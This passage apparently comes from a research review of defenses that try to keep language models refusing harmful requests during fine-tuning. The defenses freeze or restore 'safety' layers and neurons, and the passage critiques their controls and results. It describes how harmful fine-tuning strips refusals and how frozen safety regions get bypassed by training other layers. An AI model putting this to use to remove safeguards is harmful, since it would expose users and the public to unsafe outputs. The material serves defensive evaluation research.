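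Refusal also depends on which layer is trainable. With only the first layer trainable, refusal was generally lower, at 11–70% in OLMo-2-7B and 58–96% in OLMo-2-13B. When two layers were trainable, the 13B model kept most of its refusals only if those layers were the last two. Freezing 39 of 40 layers hardly identifies a region, and it leaves the model little capacity to learn the customer's task.

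In the other four models, a single trainable layer at the top reduced refusal to 11% or less, but the answers were not always harmful. Llama-Guard rated 45–62% of Llama's answers unsafe in this condition but only 0–3% of Qwen's.

Training only the bottom four layers reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models, and Llama-Guard rated 50–95% of the answers unsafe. Any defense that freezes only a middle block can therefore be bypassed at least by training the bottom layers. Training only the top four layers removed most refusals in five models, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57–69% of prompts.

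### Redundancy

The simplest explanation for relocation is that many sets of parameters can produce the same change in behavior. If so, freezing one set only makes training use another.

Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026), in *SliceFine*, make this argument for fine-tuning in general. They define a slice as a group of neighboring rows or columns in one weight matrix. They hypothesize that training only one slice of a pretrained model, even one chosen at random, can improve performance on a new task if the slice is wide enough, and that training a few slices spread over the layers can match full fine-tuning. They report that one row or column per matrix is often wide enough. In a matrix 4,096 wide, that is about 0.02% of the weights.

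Their first reason is that different slices of a matrix have similar strength. When they divided matrices from RoBERTa, an older language model, into equal groups, the eigenvalues of the groups were nearly the same. Their second reason is that a pretrained model already represents most of what a new task needs, so a small adjustment can adapt it to that task. Their proof requires that the slice can move the model's outputs in at least as many independent directions as the task needs.

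Switching from refusal to compliance may need very few directions, since the model can already give both kinds of answer. The argument therefore probably applies here, although Kowsher and colleagues studied ordinary language and vision tasks. Their main method also moves the trainable slice to a new position every 500 steps, so its results don't all come from one fixed slice.

Li and Kim found something similar with the units their search ranked least important. They trained only this redundant 20% of units in the original Llama-7B on Alpaca, for twice as many passes as the full model. The model's score for helpful answers in the first turn of a conversation rose from 1.32 to 3.5, compared with 2.83 when they trained all parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it gained only about a quarter as much as the fully trained model. The redundant label is therefore a poor guide to what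 units can learn.

A short calculation shows how much a freeze has to cover. Let g be the gradient of the refusal gap, and let the identified region hold a share s of its squared length. For small changes, the smallest update that lowers the gap by δ has norm

δ / ‖g‖ with nothing frozen, and δ / (‖g‖ · √(1 − s)) with the region frozen.

Freezing a region with a share s of the sensitivity therefore multiplies the size of the smallest harmful update by 1/√(1 − s). If the region has half of the sensitivity, the update must be only 41% larger. At 90% it must be about three times as large, and at 99%, ten times. Fine-tuning doesn't search for the smallest harmful update, so the formula can't predict when refusals will disappear. But it shows why freezing a region can give little protection even when that region is far more important than any other.

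Ordinary training may also change a model more than is needed to remove refusal. When Lee and colleagues trained only the top four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, refusal still fell to 0–1%, although the update was only about half as large as in unrestricted training.

### What relocation means for the localization claim

Relocation is strong evidence that keeping a region intact is not enough to preserve refusal. In the runs with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the weights of those layers and their outputs on a given text were unchanged, but the model still stopped refusing. Neither damage to the region nor altered inputs can explain this, so the upper layers must have overridden or bypassed the region.

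This result doesn't show that the original model never used the region to refuse. Ablation and patching can correctly identify what a finished model depends on, even if further training can build a way around it. For example, the upper layers of the unrestricted model had changed too, but they still produced refusals when they received the original state from layer 15. Training made the upper layers sufficient to stop refusals only when the lower layers could not change.

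The transition depth shows where restoring the original state repairs a particular fine-tuned model, so a shift from layer 15 to layer 27 means that the damage takes effect at a different layer. It doesn't mean that the safety mechanism itself moved, and the frozen mechanism may still be working. To show that refusal had moved, a researcher would need a model that still refuses, in which ablating the old region has little effect and ablating a new one removes the refusals.

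The evidence also covers a narrow range of training. Only one model has results for the full series of frozen boundaries, and all the relocation measurements used 100 examples from one harmful dataset. The same freeze on Llama preserved nearly all refusals when training used five harmful examples, so the other routes were either harder to reach or needed more training. Training on harmless data might not lead to them, because it doesn't directly reward harmful answers. Testing this would require repeating the series on a dataset such as Alpaca, with enough examples to make the unprotected model lose its refusals.

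## Checking a published protection method

Papers on protection methods usually compare a protected model with an unprotected one. To judge the localization claim, a reader needs to know what else differed between the two. Li and Kim's freezing experiment is good practice because it includes several useful controls but no run that freezes random units.

### What the freeze achieved

Before training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, Li and Kim froze one of two sets of units. The smaller set contained the safety-only units (1.3% of all units) and the highest-ranked complex units (another 6%). The larger set contained the safety-only units and all the complex units, about 72% of the model. They tested each trained version on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the high-harm rate is the share of answers rated 5.

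This rate was 0.3% in the original model, 16.1% after unprotected training, 7.2% with the small freeze and 4.5% with the large one. The share of the damage that each freeze prevented is therefore

small freeze: (16.1 − 7.2) / (16.1 − 0.3) = 56%

large freeze: (16.1 − 4.5) / (16.1 − 0.3) = 73%.

The unprotected model gave about 53 high-harm answers, compared with 24 with the small freeze and 15 with the large freeze. The drop from 53 to 24 is too large for the choice of prompts to explain. The drop from 24 to 15 could be chance, and the results include no repeated seeds to check this.

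The high-harm rate also makes freezing look more effective for these models than any of the other four scores do. By those four, which use refusal phrases, Llama-Guard or GPT-4's average rating, the small freeze prevented 39% to 54% of the damage and the large one prevented 63% to 72%. The next table shows how the high-harm rate changed with other models and data.

| Model | Training data | Original | Unprotected | Small freeze | Large freeze | Damage prevented, small | Damage prevented, large |
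|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 56% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 44% | 53% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | 0.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 51% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% | 18% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% | 26% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% | 22% | 31% |
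| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% | 4% | 8% |

Freezing reduced the damage in every row, but Llama-2 was the only model where it prevented about half or more of it. Li and Kim argue that a model with weak initial safety, such as Mistral, can't be expected to stay safe. That explains Mistral's high rates better than it explains why freezing prevented so little of the increase.

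To save computing power, Li and Kim also froze Llama-3's first 12 layers. The heading of their results suggests they did this in every Llama-3 run, including the unprotected one. If so, freezing six of the seven published safety layers, together with everything below them, did not stop the high-harm rate from rising from 3% to 37% on Dolly. If they did it only in the protected runs, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from those 12 layers.

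The method's best result may be against deliberate attacks. Li and Kim tested the Llama-2 models with three automated techniques that search for prompts to get around refusals. The small freeze prevented 65% to 80% of the rise in successful attacks after training on Alpaca, and 43% to 77% after training on Dolly. A method that only preserved the wording of refusals would probably have done worse.

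In the 2026 NC State press release *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, Jianwei Li describes the frozen model as retaining the safety characteristics of the original. This claim is too strong for every model tested. Even in the best row of the table, the model with the large freeze gave about 15 high-harm answers where the original model gave one.

### Equal learning, unequal training

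Li and Kim doubled the number of training epochs (passes through the data) for the frozen models, which brought their final training loss down to the unprotected model's level or below. This control, which many evaluations could copy, makes it unlikely that the frozen models kept their refusals simply because they failed to fit the data.

They also compared accuracy on ten general tasks. For Llama-2, the unweighted average was 60.0% for the original model, 60.7% after ordinary Alpaca training and 60.7% with freezing. Freezing did not harm general ability. But the training loss is better evidence of how much each model learned from Alpaca, because ordinary training raised the task average by less than one point, which leaves little room to detect a difference between the two trained models.

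However, doubling the epochs could itself account for some of the frozen models' advantage, because harmfulness often declines after the first one or two epochs, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. Another unprotected run with the doubled number of epochs would show how much.

The training schedule is a second difference. Li and Kim note under their results that they trained the model for one epoch with the large freeze before switching to the small one. The note follows a remark about Llama-3, so it may apply only to that model. If it also applies to Llama-2, the 56% is not the effect of freezing 7% of the units, because 72% of them were frozen for part of the training. A control would have to be trained in the same two stages.

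Comparisons between papers should also account for how much safety each model loses without protection. Li and Kim present their method as far more robust than the one tested by Wei and colleagues, whose freeze failed after only 50 Alpaca examples, while theirs held after all 52,000. But Li and Kim's freeze had much less damage to prevent. Without protection, attack success on AdvBench, scored by refusal phrases, was only 5.3% after all of Alpaca in their study, compared with 91% after 50 examples in the earlier one. Training settings and prompt format probably account for most of the gap, and only a test of both selections of frozen parameters under the same conditions could show which one protects better.

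Training on GSM8K also gave very different results in two studies. After this training, without protection, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 41% of harmful requests in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and 5.4% in those by Li and Kim, although both groups used requests from the same benchmark and scored the answers by searching for key phrases.

### Why LoRA is not a matched control

Li and Kim anticipated the objection that any freeze might have worked. To answer it, they compared their method with three kinds of training that leave most or all of the original weights alone:

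- LoRA adds a low-rank update to the attention matrices.
- LLaMA-Adapter inserts small trainable modules between layers.
- Prefix tuning trains extra vectors that every layer receives along with its normal input.

On Alpaca, these methods gave high-harm rates of 25.2%, 26.4% and 24.8%, compared with 16.1% for full fine-tuning and 4.5% for the large freeze. On Dolly, the three rates were between 26.5% and 27.9%, compared with 18.8% for full fine-tuning and 9.0% for the large freeze. Li and Kim conclude that their method works mainly because it finds the right components, and that freezing alone would not have been enough.

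The comparison refutes one simple form of generic regularization, that training fewer parameters always makes a model safer. All three methods train only a small number of parameters, yet they did more damage than full fine-tuning. But the comparison doesn't test whether freezing a random 7% of units would have protected the model.

LoRA can change every neuron in the matrices it is attached to, including those that matter for safety. Freezing leaves the chosen neurons unchanged and lets the others change freely. The two restrictions are so different that the failure of one is weak evidence about the other.

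The settings also differed. Adapters and prefix tuning used a learning rate 100 times that of LoRA, and all three methods trained for one epoch. Li and Kim followed the recommended settings for each method, which is reasonable for comparing them as a user would apply them but doesn't ensure that the updates are equal in size or that the models reach the same training loss. Some of the figures come from the earlier paper by Qi and colleagues, so the runs were not all part of one experiment. The ranking can also reverse. Cao and colleagues found less harmful compliance after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in Llama-3.1-8B.

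Prefix tuning counts against the localization claim. It changes none of the model's original weights, so every safety-only unit and every complex unit stays frozen. If keeping those weights intact were enough to preserve safety, prefix tuning should have been at least as safe as the large freeze, but its high-harm rate was more than five times as high. This is probably because the added vectors change the signals that reach the frozen units or outweigh what those units contribute. Li and Kim's method may still work for ordinary fine-tuning, but if so, its success depends on how the rest of the model trains as well as on the frozen units.

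### Other selections of similar size

The version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026 contains a closer comparison. Li and Kim froze parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat chosen by two other safety searches, approximately matching the number of frozen parameters. They tested the neurons selected by Zhao and colleagues' search, both at the selection's normal size and enlarged to 6.3% of the model. They also tested layers 6 to 14, the block identified in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. Those layers contain 28.1% of the parameters, so Li and Kim enlarged their own selection to 28.1% for that comparison.

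The table shows the share of answers that Llama-Guard rated unsafe. In the original model it was 2.4% on HEx-PHI and 0.2% on AdvBench.

| Parameters frozen | Share of model | HEx-PHI after Alpaca | HEx-PHI after GSM8K | AdvBench after Alpaca | AdvBench after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.4% | 17.9% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Neuron search | 0.4% | 13.3% | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Neuron search, enlarged | 6.3% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
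| Safety-only and top complex units | 7.3% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Layers 6–14 | 28.1% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Safety-only and more complex units | 28.1% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Safety-only and all complex units | 72% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Li and Kim's selection did better than the neuron search and the layers at similar size in every column, and under the other two scorers as well. It also matched the layers on HEx-PHI while freezing about a quarter as many parameters. These results are evidence that the choice of units matters.

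The size of the difference depends on the benchmark. On HEx-PHI, freezing the enlarged neuron selection achieved 95% of the small freeze's gain after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 86% after GSM8K. The Alpaca results differed by only one unsafe answer, 41 against 40. On AdvBench, freezing the enlarged selection achieved 74% of the gain after GSM8K, but after Alpaca it left the model slightly less safe than no freeze, with 18 unsafe answers out of 520 against 14. Differences of a few answers between single runs are weak evidence either way.

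However, a rival safety search is not a neutral control. If it protects nearly as well, the two searches may have found many of the same important units, or freezing any 6% or 7% might have helped. The overlap between the selections would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and Kim do not report it. When they list the steps they took to make the comparison fair, they also don't say whether the rival runs received the doubled epochs or reached the same training loss.

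The comparison also doesn't test the full RSN-Tune method that Zhao and colleagues proposed for fine-tuning. Li and Kim describe RSN-Tune as freezing safety neurons. In the original paper, it uses a small set of refusals to train the safety neurons that don't overlap with foundation neurons, and then fine-tunes the strengthened model on the new task. The table therefore compares ways of choosing neurons to freeze and doesn't rank the two defenses.

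### The random freeze that is missing

The paper doesn't test freezing an equal number of random units, which would show how much of the benefit depends on which units are frozen. On Alpaca, the small freeze lowered the high-harm rate from 16.1% to 7.2%. If freezing random units lowered it to 9%, the generic share of that reduction would be (16.1 − 9)/(16.1 − 7.2), or 80%, and the choice of units would explain little. If freezing random units lowered it only to 15%, the generic share would be 12%, which would strongly support the search.

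The existing results give some reason to expect a low share. Protecting 72% of the units instead of 7% prevented only another 17 points of damage, and Li and Kim found that the benefit leveled off once they froze more than about 9% of the complex units. A good ranking should produce this pattern, since the most useful units come first. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the first tenth of the ranked weights had almost no effect. But a generic benefit that reaches its limit quickly would give the same curve, so the random runs are still necessary.

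The random runs should match the small freeze by layer and matrix and follow the same schedule, including any first epoch with the large freeze. They should also continue until they reach the same training loss. The large freeze is much harder to control for, because a random 72% of the model would also contain about 72% of the safety-only units. The random run would therefore look good even if the safety region were perfect.

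Li and Kim's categories provide a control set that doesn't overlap with the safety selection. In Llama-2, the utility-only units (13.3%) and the redundant units (14.8%) together make up 28.1% of all units, the same share as the enlarged safety selection in the table above. Comparing the effects of freezing the control set and the safety selection would take one extra training run per seed. The control is biased in the search's favor because the signals through redundant units vary little, so freezing those units may hardly restrain training. If freezing the control set still protected nearly as well as freezing the safety selection, that would seriously weaken the localization claim.

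### Controls reported for seven methods

The next table covers the same questions for other methods described earlier. SPPFT, the method in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, freezes some of a model's middle layers. NLSR looks for safety neurons whose behavior has drifted after fine-tuning and restores them. "Not found" means the method's own paper appears to contain no test that addresses the question. "Not checked" means the paper may or may not contain one. "Outside test" marks a result from other researchers.

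| Method | Equal-sized control | Norm control | Ablation | Repeated search | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit freezing | Random units not found; two rival selections did worse | Not found, but training loss matched | Removing safety-only units raised attack success by 41 points, redundant units by 2 | Not found | 66% of safety-only units changed category; no baseline |
| RSN-Tune | Not found | Not found | Removing safety neurons raised harmful answers by 83 points, random neurons by 2 | Overlap across languages mostly below 30%; outside test: IoU of 0.48–0.62 for ten datasets | Not found |
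| SPPFT | Outside tests: no clear advantage on harmful data, some advantage on image data | Not checked | Not checked | Outside test: general depth stable, exact edges not | Not checked |
| NLSR | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Outside test: IoU of 0.01–0.45 for ten datasets | Detecting drifted neurons is part of the method |
| Safe LoRA | Outside test: random subspace did worse but left a larger update | Outside test: equal shrinkage achieved 56–68% of the gain | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
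| AsFT | A penalty on the alignment direction itself left harmfulness high | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| NeST | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | IoU of 77% between seeds and 90% between sets of harmful prompts | Not checked |

The two ablation results at the top are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhao and colleagues have the better control, since they also removed an equal number of random neurons. Removing about 0.5% of neurons, chosen by their search, raised the average rate of harmful answers from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with 6.0% for random neurons. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 19.0% to 82.8% with the chosen neurons and to 21.9% with random ones. On Mistral, it rose from 36.7% to 86.5% with the chosen neurons and to 38.6% with random ones. Removing the chosen neurons lowered general ability by one to three points, only slightly more than removing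 random ones.

This is very good evidence that the finished models need these neurons to refuse. The evidence would be better if the random sets had matched the chosen ones by matrix type, since the safety neurons are mostly in attention.

Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the random control for fine-tuning, where the defense has to work. After training on GSM8K, Llama-2 had a harmful rate of 26% with RSN-Tune and 41% without it, so RSN-Tune prevented 37% of the damage. On Mistral, the rate was 41% with RSN-Tune and 79% without it. Both models learned the task about as well with RSN-Tune as without it, scoring 26.2% against 26.5% on GSM8K for Llama-2 and 63.2% against 63.4% for Mistral.

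One comparison in that experiment comes close to a control. SN-Tune, a simpler version that strengthens all the safety neurons, including those that overlap with foundation neurons, prevented only 7% of the damage on Llama-2 and 16% on Mistral. So extra refusal training alone was not enough, and leaving out the shared neurons evidently helped. The experiment still lacks a run that strengthens an equal number of random neurons outside the foundation set. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to a shortage of safety neurons that don't overlap. Repeating the experiment with a larger selection could test that explanation.

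They searched with prompts in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and any two languages typically shared less than 30% of their safety neurons. They take this to mean that each language has its own safety neurons. They did not check whether an unstable search could explain the low overlap, but results from Li and colleagues suggest that it does not. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of search on ten English datasets with the same three models. The ten-way IoU was at least 0.57, so any two of the regions they found must have shared at least 57% of their neurons. The lower overlap between languages is therefore probably a real effect of language, so a defense based on an English search might protect refusals in Thai much less well.

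According to its abstract, SPPFT, which freezes the safety layers, preserves security better than full fine-tuning does. Li and Kim, who were promoting a rival method, found independent support for this on harmless data. By Llama-Guard's ratings on HEx-PHI, freezing layers 6 to 14 prevented 39% of the damage from both Alpaca and GSM8K. However, Li and Kim did not try freezing a different block of nine layers on either dataset. The image-training study by Lee, Kim and colleagues did compare different blocks, though of unequal size, and the results favored the published layers.

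Safe LoRA has in one respect passed the most demanding control of the seven, because an operator of its kind restored more refusals after ordinary attacks than equal shrinkage did. The best evidence for AsFT is that the direction of its penalty mattered, and the best evidence for NeST is that its search was stable. These results can't be ranked because they measure different things.

NLSR edits the model after training, so testing it requires a different version of the equal-sized control. Restoring neurons toward a safer state undoes part of the fine-tuning update, and undoing any part of that update may bring back refusals. The control should therefore undo the same amount of change in an equal number of other neurons, which requires no further training.

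### An order of work for a small budget

Repeating a search or running an ablation takes little computing power, but neither shows why a defense worked. When computing power is limited, a sensible order for the tests is as follows.

1. **Check the unprotected run.** It should have lost a substantial share of its refusals, and it should match the defended run in number of epochs and in how well it learned the task. If the defended model trained for longer, train the unprotected model for as long. Score both with refusal phrases and with a judge of harmful content.
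2. **Shrink the unprotected update.** Multiply it by several factors, including the one that matches the defended model's norm, and score each copy on refusals and on the new task. This takes no training. If a shrunken copy does as well on both, the defense has no demonstrated advantage from its location, and a user could adopt the simpler method.
3. **Freeze one random set of equal size**, matched by layer and matrix. For a projection, use a random subspace and rescale the result to equal norm, which again takes no training. If this control preserves as many refusals as the defense, the remaining steps can wait.
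4. **Add random sets until there are 19.** That is the minimum for a p-value of 0.05. Use a smaller training set for this step, provided that it still damages the unprotected model.
5. **Change the data and raise the dose.** Test the defense on harmless data, on a mixture with a few harmful examples, and on a larger number of them. This shows where the protection ends.
6. **Repeat the search, then ablate and track the region.** These tests help to explain a defense that has passed the earlier ones, or to find out why it fails at a higher dose.

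The fourth step need not take much compute. Cao and colleagues found that 1,600 Alpaca examples were enough to weaken refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Wei and colleagues found that refusal fell sharply in Llama-2-7B-Chat after 50. If the defended model, 19 random controls and one unprotected model each train for two passes over 1,600 examples, the 21 runs process 67,200 examples in total. A single defended run on the full Alpaca dataset, with the number of epochs doubled, processes at least 104,000.
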